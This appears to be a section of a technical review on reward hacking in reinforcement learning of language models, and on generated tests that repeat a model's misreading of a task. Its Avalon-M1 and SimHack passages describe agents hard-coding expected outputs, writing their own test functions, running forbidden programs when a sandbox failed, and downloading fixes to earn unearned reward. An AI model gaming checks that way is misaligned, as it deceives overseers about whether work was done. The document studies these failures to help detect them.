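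People can supply independent solutions too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a manual repair of a coding benchmark that fixed or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Reviewing the flagged tasks took 23 engineers 404 hours. In 141 of the 480, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions never mentioned, so a reasonable solution could fail. The usual remedy was to state the missing requirement. For repairs made during the engineers' review, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new instructions. The repair was accepted only if that solution passed the tests.

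Dan and colleagues used strong models to help find such cases. They ran four agent set-ups on every task and had a model judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This flagged 39 tasks that an earlier review of the task files had not flagged.

Once training has begun, the results can point to false negatives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, describes a search for nearly identical solutions that had received different grades. It also describes using models to examine tasks that no attempt had solved, to determine whether the task was hard or the grading was broken.

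False positives need a separate search. The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro discarded 33 tasks whose tests were too weak and repaired another by adding one assertion, but they wrote no new tests for such tasks. Rajan later sampled 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, gave a language model one attempt at each with the tests visible and one without, and found exploits on 23. For each exploit, Rajan then produced a test that it fails and the reference solution passes.

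## Whether these checks find what training later exploits

Training moves the policy towards whatever earns reward, so reward code that scores nearly all of a tester's inputs correctly can still score most of the trained policy's outputs incorrectly.

### How a small error becomes a large loss

The key-and-exit code with the one-time bonus has this problem. A 10-by-10 grid has at most 1,000 possible steps, and the code gives the wrong reward only on the four or fewer that enter the exit without the key, so it is right on about 99.6% of steps. But the best policy under this code goes straight to the exit without the key, so it takes one of those steps in every episode and never completes the task.

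The same gap exists for any reward function. Suppose all runs have the same length. Let e(x) be the size of the reward error on step x, d(x) the share of test inputs that are step x, and η(x) the share of its time that a policy spends on x. Then

average error in testing: ε = Σ d(x)·e(x)

average error for the policy: Σ η(x)·e(x)

The shares η(x) are the policy's occupancy measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses them as weights, so that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards and training is a search over the possible weights. Moving the weights in the direction that raises a flawed reward fastest may raise the true reward only for a while.

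Let C be the largest ratio η(x)/d(x) for any step and any policy. The average error for a policy is then at most C·ε. The code can overrate the policy that training finds by that much, and underrate the truly best policy by the same amount. If training finds the policy with the highest reward under the code, the loss in true reward per step is at most

2·C·ε

A small enough test error therefore guarantees a small loss, but C is usually huge. If a tester samples 1,000 steps evenly and a policy could spend all its time on one of them, C is 1,000. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 per step, the average test error must not exceed 0.00005. A single step with an error of 1 produces an average of 0.001, 20 times the limit. In practice, the tester must check every step to get the guarantee.

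Fluri and colleagues study this gap for rewards learned from data in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. The inequality above also holds for reward code, because it doesn't depend on how the reward was produced. However, a learned reward is usually slightly wrong almost everywhere, while code is often exactly right on most inputs and badly wrong on one branch. Average error is therefore even less informative for code, but a tester can read the branches and write a test for each, which nobody can do with a neural network.

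A language model can write so many different answers that C has no useful limit. But a short training run changes the model's answers only to a limited extent, so answers sampled before training may resemble those that training will reward. Results for learned rewards support choosing test inputs this way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared several ways to predict which reward model would train the best language model. Accuracy on examples from the training set was a much better predictor than accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, which correlated negatively with how good the trained model was.

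The inequality limits what a tester can guarantee, but checks may still find some exploits or identify the tasks where the reward code is most likely to reward wrong behaviour.

### Errors that training can reach

A verifier's error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the mathematics questions used in training. The model still reached 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% without the reversals, but another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

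Much rarer errors can do more harm if the model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled study that the survey also describes, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with verifiers that accepted wrong answers if they had a particular feature. Accuracy after training was 85.6% with a correct verifier, but 0.6% when the word "python" triggered the false reward. When the opening word "Certainly" triggered it, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it brought too little extra reward.

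In these experiments, the damage followed the product of two quantities:

initial frequency of the trigger × average extra reward for using it

A tester can estimate both before training by sampling answers from the untrained model, noting which contain the feature, and comparing the rewards of answers with and without it. But someone must first think of the feature, and the sample must be large enough to contain it.

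### Ranking tasks before training

Ray tried simple optimisers on planted bugs, whereas Zhang trained language models using the original tests for the MBPP programming exercises, a flawed verifier that people use.

Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 exercises. One copy earned reward for passing the original tests and the other for passing the much larger extended set, with everything else the same. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds, training for 400 steps each time, and wrote down the main predictions and thresholds before collecting the results.

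Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and calculated

leakiness = programs that pass the original tests but fail the extended ones / programs that pass the original tests

If 12 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and 3 of those fail the extended ones, the leakiness is 25%. This audit requires only one round of sampling and running the programs, with no training.

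The audit predicted where training would reward suspect programs. Across 216 exercises, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests during training (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation hardly changed when Zhang allowed for the difficulty of the exercises. On the 77 exercises the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The correlations for two other small models were 0.81 and 0.70.

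The correlation probably overstates how well the audit predicts rewards for wrong programs, because both measurements came from the same extended tests. If one of those tests rejects correct code, the exercise looks leaky both before and during training. This is a real concern, since Zhang could confirm only about half of the suspect programs as wrong. However, 94% of the exercises in that review had at least one program confirmed wrong, so defective tests can't explain the whole pattern.

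The audit also missed leaks in 74 exercises, which were exposed by programs written during training. It typically had only 14 programs per exercise that passed the original tests, too few to detect these leaks. If 5% of passing programs are wrong, a sample of 14 will contain no wrong ones 49% of the time. Most of the missed leaks were small, and the extra exercises added almost nothing to the total.

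Such a ranking is useful for deciding what to repair first, because about half of the suspect rewards came from 18 exercises. The rankings were similar across the three models, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75, so an audit with one model gives some guidance about another.

### Why the wrong programs did not spread

The flawed tests did little measurable harm to the trained model. On 292 exercises kept out of training, the copy trained with the extended tests did better by 0.20 percentage points. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest difference to treat as harmless. During training, however, the copy with the original tests had earned 8.37 points more reward, so judging ability by training reward would have overestimated that copy.

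The training method helps explain why wrong programs didn't displace correct ones. For each exercise, the model writes eight programs, and training reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Suppose five programs pass the original tests and two of those are wrong. All five get the same reward and reinforcement, so training makes passing programs more common but doesn't favour the wrong ones. All the reinforcement goes to wrong programs only when every passing program is wrong. In the main experiment, that was the case in 11.9% of groups with at least one passing program, counting a program as wrong if it failed the extended tests.

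Zhang describes this as selection of errors the model already makes rather than learned exploitation. If the model had been learning to exploit the tests, the share of suspect programs among the rewarded ones should have grown, but it was already at its long-run level in the first steps and showed no upward trend. Zhang also resampled the untrained models on 11 persistent errors. For 9 of them, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' suspect programs as it was after training. On the exercise with the most persistent error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on a single exploit.

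A follow-up with the two other models doubled the training to 800 steps, and the share of suspect programs again did not grow. The evidence is good for one of these models, but for the other, Zhang calculates that the experiment had a roughly 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

These results apply to short exercises and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The flaws were also hard for a model to learn to exploit, because a wrong program that passes weak tests on one exercise usually gets no reward on the next. A model has much more opportunity to learn a trick that works on every exercise.

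### Predicting when an exploit takes over

Deng and colleagues studied such a trick in SimHack. In their main environment, the prompt tells the model that the function `run_tests()` will check its program, but doesn't show the function. If the model writes its own `run_tests()` and the program passes it, the model earns full reward. This works on all 992 problems.

The researchers define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts use the exploit. They sampled 1,024 attempts per problem from the untrained models, which gave them a good estimate of the initial exploit rate. A model that started with a higher rate could still reach onset much later than one that started with a lower rate.

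Other training choices also affected when exploitation began. Giving the model more attempts per problem could make it start earlier, probably because a rare exploit is then more likely to appear and earn its first reward. Exploitation also started earlier when the problems were ordered from easy to hard than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because few correct programs remain to compete with the exploit by the time the hard problems arrive.

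A second environment shows how an audit could rank the wrong fault first. The prompt displayed a few example tests, and passing those was enough for full reward. At the start, ordinary faulty programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common, while programs with the expected outputs written into them were much rarer, but the rarer behaviour eventually dominated training. This fits the contrast with Zhang's experiment, because a model can get full reward on every problem by writing the displayed outputs into its program, while an ordinary mistake is specific to one problem.

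SimHack, a simulator built from earlier training runs, can predict when hacking starts better than the initial rate can. It tracks how often the model solves or hacks each problem, and learns from the earlier runs how a reward for a behaviour on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would start in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups.

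| Prediction from | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Five real runs did worse because onset varies widely between repeated runs. Eight set-ups are few for a rank correlation, but the predictions were also useful in practice. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orders for the problems, and in real training, onset came 97% later on average with those orders than with four standard ones.

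The reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the simulator saves GPU time once there are three or more set-ups to compare. The simulator needs runs in which the exploit has already appeared and a detector that recognises it, so it can help a tester manage a known loophole but not find an unknown one.

Zhang's and Deng's results are compatible because they concern different predictions. Within one training set-up, an audit can rank tasks by how much reward will go to the kinds of errors the model already makes, but it can't predict when a general trick will become dominant or whether a rare trick will become more frequent than a common one.

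### What Avalon-M1's training run uncovered

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project, in which a 120-billion-parameter language model was trained to work as a team of up to nine agents. The training used 147 environments, including software projects, scientific problems and trading tasks. The developers audited the environments before launch but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

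Every one to three days, they searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for signs of trouble, such as attempts to read the grader's files or large groups of sessions with identical scores. They also rebuilt the work submitted in the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it did. The table lists the main faults that affected whether the reward was deserved. An environment can appear in several rows.

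| Fault found in the session records | Environments |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed the answer or hidden tests | 60 |
| Wrong grading or impossible tasks | 34 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| A program passed its work to an existing tool | 15 |
| Agents could recover the solution from files, version history or the network | 14 |
| The reward favoured the wrong behaviour, such as making more tool calls | 11 |
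| A program stored the expected outputs in a table | 2 |

Zarov and colleagues report that many of these kinds of fault were first discovered in the agents' sessions, not in code review. They don't count the faults that the earlier audits removed, so nobody can calculate what share of the exploits those audits caught. The 305 fixes also include crashes and agents interfering with each other's files, so there were fewer than 305 exploits.

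Simple tests could have found some of these faults before launch. In one environment, agents had to write a graphics driver, and failure was the expected result in 93% of the visible test cases for one function. A driver that always reported failure there scored between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best honest driver scored 0.37. A tester would notice this in minutes by submitting a program that always gives the same answer. Chen's do-nothing episode tests a verifier for agents in a similar way. The developers now include such tests, which require programs that always pass, always fail or print nothing to score about zero.

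Safeguards need tests too. One agent was supposed to write a Redis server from scratch in Rust, but the main function of its submission started a Python server. A sandbox should have prevented this, but it failed to start in that environment, and the grader silently ran the program without it. A test that checks whether the sandbox blocks a forbidden program would have exposed the problem.

In another environment, where the task was to write a C compiler, an agent got around an existing property test. The grader also used altered copies of the test programs, with new variable names and different spacing, to catch compilers that only stored the expected outputs. The agent ran the standard compiler, gcc, on the visible programs and stored the outputs in a table under keys that ignored names, spacing and comments. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289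 for the best honest compiler. The property was true, but the test covered only the changes its designers had thought of. Other changes, such as extra parentheses and rewritten constants, made the table fail 98.6% of the time, although Zarov and colleagues consider only freshly generated programs a complete fix.

Many of the other faults were outside the reward code. If an error message reveals the answer and the agent submits it, the verifier correctly accepts it. Unit tests of the verifier alone would not catch this leak. Finding it requires testing everything the agent can see, for example by searching the feedback for the stored answer.

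Repairs also led agents to new exploits. In one set of software tasks, the developers removed later versions of the code from the version history. In an audit after this repair, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. An audit before the repair could not have shown how often agents would do this, because they still had an easier exploit.

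Checks before training clearly find some exploits, and constant answers and broken safeguards are easy to look for. Nothing in the Avalon-M1 record suggests that these checks would find most of the exploits in a large set of environments. Its developers kept finding faults by reading what trained agents did, which is also how Froger and colleagues had found the template code that fooled Gaia2's judge.

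### Certifying reward code as safe

A certificate would have to cover policies that don't exist yet, including more capable ones. In 2022, Pan and colleagues varied agents' model size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often scored higher on a flawed reward and lower on the true one. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold, and the true reward fell sharply. A tester whose agent is just below such a threshold would see no sign of the exploit.

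Later results show the same pattern, although the differences can be small. *Fidelity Regret* (2026) had language models propose designs, receive an easily computed score and try again. It then measured regret, which is how far the designs fell short by a more trustworthy standard. Average regret rose from 0.60 after one round to 0.74 after five, and it rose only when the models could see the easily computed score. Claude Opus 4.5's regret was 0.053 higher than that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. Rajan's stronger attacker likewise found more exploits in the same coding tests.

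A verifier's measured accuracy can also depend on which model writes the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that works without a reference answer and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They suspect that audits on a fixed set of answers understate how often training will produce exploitable false positives, but no study they reviewed had measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

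Exhaustive checking can provide assurance for small problems. In one test, *Fidelity Regret* went through the possible designs to calculate in advance how much regret a proxy score could cause. The test used the same proposals and proxy score with two different standards. Under the first standard, the calculated regret was 0.771, and more searching raised the observed regret from 0.558 to 0.674. Under the second, the calculated regret was zero, and more searching lowered the observed regret from 0.313 to 0.199. The calculation correctly predicted in both cases whether extra optimisation would help or harm.

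The key-and-exit grid is also small enough for a program to compare the reward code with a reference reward on every possible step. If the two always agree, training cannot make them diverge on that grid. But this check shows only that the code matches the reference. If the reference is based on a misreading of the task, the code can contain the same error and still pass.

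## Whether generated tests repeat the model's misreading

A language model that writes a reward function can also write tests for it in the same reply, with little extra computation. But if the model misread the task, its tests may contain the same misreading, and the code will pass them. The risk depends largely on where the tests' expected results come from.

Most of the evidence concerns ordinary programs, not reward code. The exceptions are a study of answer keys in self-training and a thesis in which a proof checker supplied the reward. None of the studies measures how often tests generated for a robot's or game's reward function repeat a misreading in that function.

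### Where the expected result comes from

The expected result of a test can come from the code, from the model's own reading of the instruction, or from someone else who knows the task. Here is one test of each kind for the key-and-exit code with the one-time bonus. This code still gives the exit reward to a robot without the key. `WALK_OUT` is the direct route to the exit.

```python
def test_copied_from_code():
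    assert abs(reward(*WALK_OUT[-2:]) - 0.95) < 1e-9

def test_same_model_same_instruction():
    assert total(WALK_OUT) > 0       # reaching the exit should pay

def test_from_task_setter():
    assert reward(*WALK_OUT[-2:]) <= 0   # no key, no exit reward
```

The model wrote the first test by reading the function and recording what it returns. It wrote the second from the instruction alone, which it misread in the same way as before. The person who set the task supplied the third.

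| Source of the expected result | Code that ignores the key | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| The code | pass (0.95) | fail (−0.05) |
| The same model, from the instruction | pass (0.5) | fail (−0.5) |
| The person who set the task | fail (0.95) | pass (−0.05) |

The first two tests also reject the corrected code, so someone who later adds the missing condition may conclude that the correction is wrong.

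Tests based on the instruction and the model's plan can catch bugs that tests copied from the code miss. The original code gave the bonus for every pick-up, so a test copied from it would record 0.15 as the right reward for the second pick-up. A model that worked from the instruction and its own plan to give the bonus once would write a test with an expected reward of −0.05, which would expose the bug.

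### The arithmetic of a shared misreading

Let m be the probability that the code misreads the task, and c the probability that the tests share the misreading when there is one. Suppose that tests based on the right reading always expose the fault. The probability that a misreading goes unseen is then

P(unseen) = m × c

Here m is the probability that the code misreads the task, and c is the probability that the tests repeat the misreading when it does. If the code and the tests misread the task equally often and independently of each other, c equals m. With m = 0.2, independent tests let through 4 misread functions out of every 100 functions written. That number rises to 12 if c = 0.6 and to 20 if c = 1.

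Tests can also misread the task when the code is right. If they misread it as often as the code does overall, and there is only one plausible misreading, 100 reward functions divide as follows:

| c | Misread, passes | Misread, fails | Correct, fails | Misread share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| 0.6 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 of 84 (14%) |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 of 100 (20%) |

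When c is 1, every function passes and a fifth of them are based on a misreading, the same share as before testing. A tester who sees only passes can't tell whether the code is good or the tests repeat its mistakes. Independent tests produce more failures, but half of those in this example are false alarms, so someone has to check each failure against the task to decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

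Generating more tests from the same misreading doesn't help, because tests that expect the wrong behaviour can't expose the fault.

### Tests written from existing code

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) asked four language models whether test assertions, the lines that state the expected result, were correct. The tests came from 24 Java projects. The models saw the original code in some cases and a copy with a planted fault in others.

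GPT-4o-mini accepted correct assertions 60% of the time when the accompanying code was correct and 47% of the time when it was faulty. With the fullest prompt, the drop ranged from 7 to 16 percentage points across the four models. The researchers conclude that the models follow what the code does more than what it should do.

In the same results, GPT-4o-mini also accepted fewer wrong assertions next to faulty code than next to correct code (22% compared with 34%), so part of the effect may be that models reject more assertions of every kind when the code looks odd. The models tested are old by now.

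In a second set of tests, written by developers, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1% when the researchers replaced descriptive test and variable names with labels such as `test0` and `var0`. Models evidently infer part of the intended behaviour from the words around the code. In the key-and-exit function, those words would probably mislead them, because the comment next to the exit reward reads "task complete".

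Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) later measured the effect on whole test suites in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write ten programs for each task in three collections of Python exercises. For each task they kept the wrong program that failed the fewest reference tests, and dropped the task if that program failed more than half of them. A model then wrote tests, and they counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the wrong program and passed on the reference solution.

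Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults. When the model wrote them in the same conversation, after the faulty program, they detected about 14%. The gap appeared for all five models.

In fresh conversations, giving the models the faulty code as well as the description lowered detection by 9 to 18 points, depending on the model. Detection was only 1.9 points higher with both than with the code alone, and the difference was not significant for any model.

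The researchers also asked the models to reason step by step or to review and correct their tests, but neither closed the gap. With the review step, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still detected fewer faults than it had from the description alone. Line coverage was above 90% in almost every set-up, so it doesn't explain the gap.

The most likely explanation is wrong expected results. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the other tests but detected it more often. A test can trigger a fault without detecting it if it runs the faulty case and asserts the faulty output. This explanation is an inference, because the researchers did not examine the assertions directly.

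*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that tests written from incorrect code passed more often on that code. It also found that models seemed less misled by their own incorrect code than by incorrect code from elsewhere. Its comparison for Llama 3 suggests that the source of the code matters, though this evidence comes from only one model.

### Revising a test until it passes

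Many test-writing tools make the problem worse by running each new test on the code and asking the model to change the test if it fails. This is meant to remove broken tests, but it also removes correct tests that fail because the code is faulty.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied this using 145 past changes to SciPy, pandas and Qiskit, three large Python libraries. They planted faults that the project's own tests didn't catch, then had a model write tests for the faulty version without seeing the correct one. The model could revise each test for up to six turns.

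They sorted the tests by running them on both versions.

| Faulty version | Correct version | Name | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | fail | fault-enforcing | 8–17% |
| fail | pass | fault-revealing | 2.4–4.8% |
| pass | pass | weak | most of the rest, with the invalid tests |
| fail | fail | invalid | |

The share of revealing tests, though small, is higher than it would be with a tool that accepts only passing tests. Such a tool would have discarded them all, because a test that passes on the faulty version can't reveal its fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the tests that still failed after the last revision so that they could count them.

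Even after several later changes to the project, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. When the researchers combined faults from many changes in one codebase, the developers' own tests detected 14% to 30% of those faults.

The same thing could easily happen with the key-and-exit code. Suppose a model's first draft of a test correctly expects −0.05 for leaving without the key. The test fails, the error message shows that the actual value is 0.95, and the quickest way to make the test pass is to copy that number into it. The revised test would then expect the code's wrong value, even though the model had first read the task correctly.

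These planted faults were small mechanical changes, which resemble bugs more than misreadings. A reversed comparison may stand out because it is inconsistent with the lines around it. Code that follows a misreading is internally consistent, so a model that reads it may be even less likely to flag the error.

### Tests written from the same instruction

Hiding the code improves the tests, but they still missed 75% of the faults in the 2026 study. That doesn't mean c is 0.75, because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept faults that are hard to find, many of them were presumably bugs rather than misreadings, and a test suite can miss a fault just because it never tries the right input.

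Vague instructions leave more room for misreading, so the researchers tested their effect by weakening the descriptions in one collection of exercises in three ways. Tests written from the weakened descriptions still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written with the code in view. For some models, they even detected more than tests written from the original descriptions.

When a model writes tests from a description, its mistakes are usually in the expected output. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano write tests from descriptions in seven benchmarks and traced the cause of each wrong test by hand. On six of the seven, between 80% and 91% of the wrong tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an invalid input. Some of the wrong outputs may be miscalculations by a model that understood the task, so these figures don't show how often the model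 misread the description.

Huang and colleagues argue that agents who discuss a test using the same description share one interpretation of it, so using several agents doesn't necessarily add a second interpretation. In their experiments, an earlier system built on such discussions had erratic results. With the same 32-billion-parameter model, it lowered the accuracy of expected outputs from 53% to 17% on one benchmark and raised it from 10% to 36% on another.

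Nexus gives four agents different roles, then has a model write a new program from the description. It runs the proposed tests on that program, and a model revises the tests that fail. When its developers evaluated Nexus on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, GPT-4.1-mini's expected outputs were right 58% of the time, compared with 46% for an older system.

Running a program should help with miscalculations, because a computer does arithmetic more reliably than a language model, but it is less clear that it helps with misreadings. Huang and colleagues describe the execution step as independent of the documentation, but a model writes the program from that same documentation. If the new program for the key-and-exit task also ignored the key, a test that required the key would fail and be sent back for correction, even though it was correct.

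### Properties and the argument from easier checking

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, call the problem a "cycle of self-deception" and propose using properties to avoid it. They argue that checking an answer is easier than producing it. A model may fail to write a sorting program and still state correctly that the output should be in order, so the properties it writes can be right even if its code is wrong.

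They tested this on 100 contest problems with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

| Problems | Correct programs | Correct verification | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91% | 94% | 97% |
| Medium | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| Hard | 32% | 76% | 88% |
| All | 63% | 87% | 93% |

The filter discards any property that contradicts the problem's published examples. Those examples come from the people who set the problem, so the results in the last column rely partly on information from outside the model. Reward code often has no such examples. For the key-and-exit task, one example showing that a robot earns no exit reward if it leaves without the key would be enough to expose the misreading.

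In a separate experiment, He and colleagues inserted the generated properties into the programs and ran them. The share of programs that gave a wrong answer without any error fell from 25.3% to 12.6%, because the properties turned the other wrong answers into visible failures. The properties, which came from a model that had read the same problem, therefore missed about half of the silent errors.

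Some of that half may not come from shared misreadings, because some of the properties that He and colleagues print are weak. For example, many wrong programs satisfy a check that the cost is not negative. If every miss came from a shared misreading, c would be about 0.5.

The argument that checking a solution is easier than writing one is convincing for mistakes of execution but much weaker for misreadings of the task. Checking that a list is in order is easier than sorting it, but only if the checker knows which order the task requires. A model that wrongly thinks the key is optional would have to correct that misunderstanding to write the right property, which is no easier than correcting it to write the right code.

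### A misreading planted on purpose

In most of these experiments, nobody knows which faults came from misreadings. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) avoided this problem in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* by deliberately training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to misread "at most n" as "less than n". Asked how many of the numbers 3, 5 and 7 are at most 5, the model would answer 1 instead of 2.

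The model then trained itself in rounds. It wrote short task descriptions, each with a program whose output served as the answer key. It attempted each task eight times from the description alone and trained on the attempts that matched the key. The key looked like an objective verifier because it came from running code.

In the first round of one run, the key repeated the misreading on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check, so c was effectively 1. They note that this was almost guaranteed, because the planting had taught the model to write programs containing the misreading. They then replaced the key with the output of programs that the unaltered model wrote from the same descriptions.

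| Source of the answer key | Right answers after three rounds, in four runs |
|---|---|
| Before self-training | 3–5% |
| The model's own programs | 0–3% |
| The unaltered model's programs | 23–58% |

The two readings give different answers to every question in this comparison. The unaltered model was known to be mostly free of the misreading, so the last row is a best case for getting the key from another source.

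A second planted misreading shows how another source can fail. The researchers taught the model to count "the k-th smallest" from zero. This time the unaltered model sometimes made the same mistake without being taught to, perhaps because positions in a Python list start at zero. It did so on 5% to 8% of these tasks in some runs and 26% to 34% in others with differently worded descriptions. The value of c for a pair of models can therefore depend on the task's wording.

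Even correct keys did little at first to fix this misreading. The procedure trained only on tasks that the model solved between one and seven times out of eight. A model that nearly always counts from zero almost never solves the tasks where that is wrong, so most of them were left out of training.

The misreading could also enter the task description. Chauhan and colleagues asked the planted model for tasks in which the limit was missing from the list, a case it had left out. None of its 2,061 checkable tasks included this case. Instead, the model often changed the description, for example by adding that the cap itself does not count. The unaltered model sometimes did this too. A program written independently from such a description will reproduce the misreading.

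The same risk applies to reward code when one model summarises the task for another. If the first model's summary is "reach the exit, collecting the key on the way if useful", a second model can understand it correctly and still write tests that the faulty code passes.

### Errors that separate authors share

Software engineers had this problem long before language models. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) examined the idea of making software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions from one specification. In a million random tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

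Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some agreement is inevitable when questions offer only a few choices, but larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even across companies and architectures.

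The 60% applies only when both models are wrong, so c also depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first is. If a second model misread half of the tasks that the first misread, and chose the same misreading in 60% of those, c would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. That is better than asking the same model twice, if the same model's c is near 1, but worse than the 0.2 that independence would give in the earlier example.

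He and colleagues also tried changing the model that wrote the properties. The table gives the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved after revision.

| Model that wrote the programs | Model that wrote the properties | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-30B | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen2.5 | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 40.0% |
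| Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 38.7% |

Switching to a different model improved results only when that model was stronger, and most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. If shared mistakes were the main obstacle, a different model should have helped in every case. He and colleagues take the steady results as evidence that their method avoids the cycle of shared mistakes. The results could also be steady because the models misread the same problems. DeepSeek built its 32-billion-parameter R1 on a Qwen model, so the models in most of these pairs are related, though their names differ.

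### Proofs of a weak specification

In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and software then checks a proof that the program meets it on every possible input. Formal verification covers inputs that tests might miss, but if the specification is wrong, the proof doesn't show that the program does what was intended.

For the key-and-exit code, a model with the misreading might specify that for every step from s to s′,

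s′ is at the exit ⇒ r(s, s′) = 0.95

The faulty code with the one-time bonus satisfies this on any map, while the corrected code would fail it. A proof checker would rightly accept the proof for the faulty code. A proof removes the risk that the tests never tried the right input, but it doesn't change m × c in the earlier arithmetic.

Tan (2026) encountered weak specifications in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, which used a proof checker as reward code. A 7-billion-parameter language model had to complete programs in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and earned full reward when the checker accepted the result. Its average reward on tasks kept out of training rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

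Tan then read the answers to five of those tasks that the model had logged throughout the run. One task was a puzzle about packing cowbells, but its specification required only that the result not be negative. The model's program returned 0 and earned full reward. In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, so the model called that function.

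In both cases, the checker correctly verified that the program met its specification, but the specification didn't describe the puzzle. Five tasks are too few to tell how much of the rise in reward came from such shortcuts, and Tan describes the inspection as diagnostic, not exhaustive.

Next, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task in a larger benchmark for difficulty, how well the specification matched the description in words, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. Of the 677 tasks from the collection used in the first run, 196 remained, although some of the others were dropped only because they were too easy.

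On the filtered tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Both the tasks and the answer format had changed between the runs, so the gap in reward doesn't measure how much the first model had earned through shortcuts. The filter also relies on a single model, Opus, to interpret each description. If a specification contained a misreading of the task and Opus misread the task in the same way, it would rate the specification as faithful and keep it.

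## Obtaining tests that do not share the misreading

Lowering c, the chance that the tests repeat a misreading, requires a judgement independent of the code writer's reading of the instruction. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Automatic methods can flag a doubtful reading with little effort, but someone who knows the task has to decide whether it is correct.

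### Tests written before the code

The easiest change is to write the tests first, in a conversation that has never contained the code. In experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, this raised the share of detected faults from about 14% to about 25%.

Hiding the code has a drawback, though. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, took tests that expose 36 real Java bugs, removed the assertions, and asked two older models, GPT-4o mini and StarCoder, to supply new ones. An answer counted as right if the test then failed on the buggy code and passed on the corrected code. The last column below shows right answers as a share of those that compiled.

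| What the model saw | Compiled | Right | Right, of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test only | 49% | 41% | 83% |
| The test and the buggy method | 59% | 40% | 68% |
| The test and the whole buggy class | 76% | 54% | 70% |

Much of the loss came from assertions that didn't compile, probably because the models had to guess names and types. The assertions that did compile were right more often when the model hadn't seen the code, although they may have involved easier bugs. A sensible compromise is to show the test writer the interface and hide the function bodies. For the key-and-exit task, that means showing the instruction, the `State` class and the arguments of `reward`, but not the line commented "task complete".

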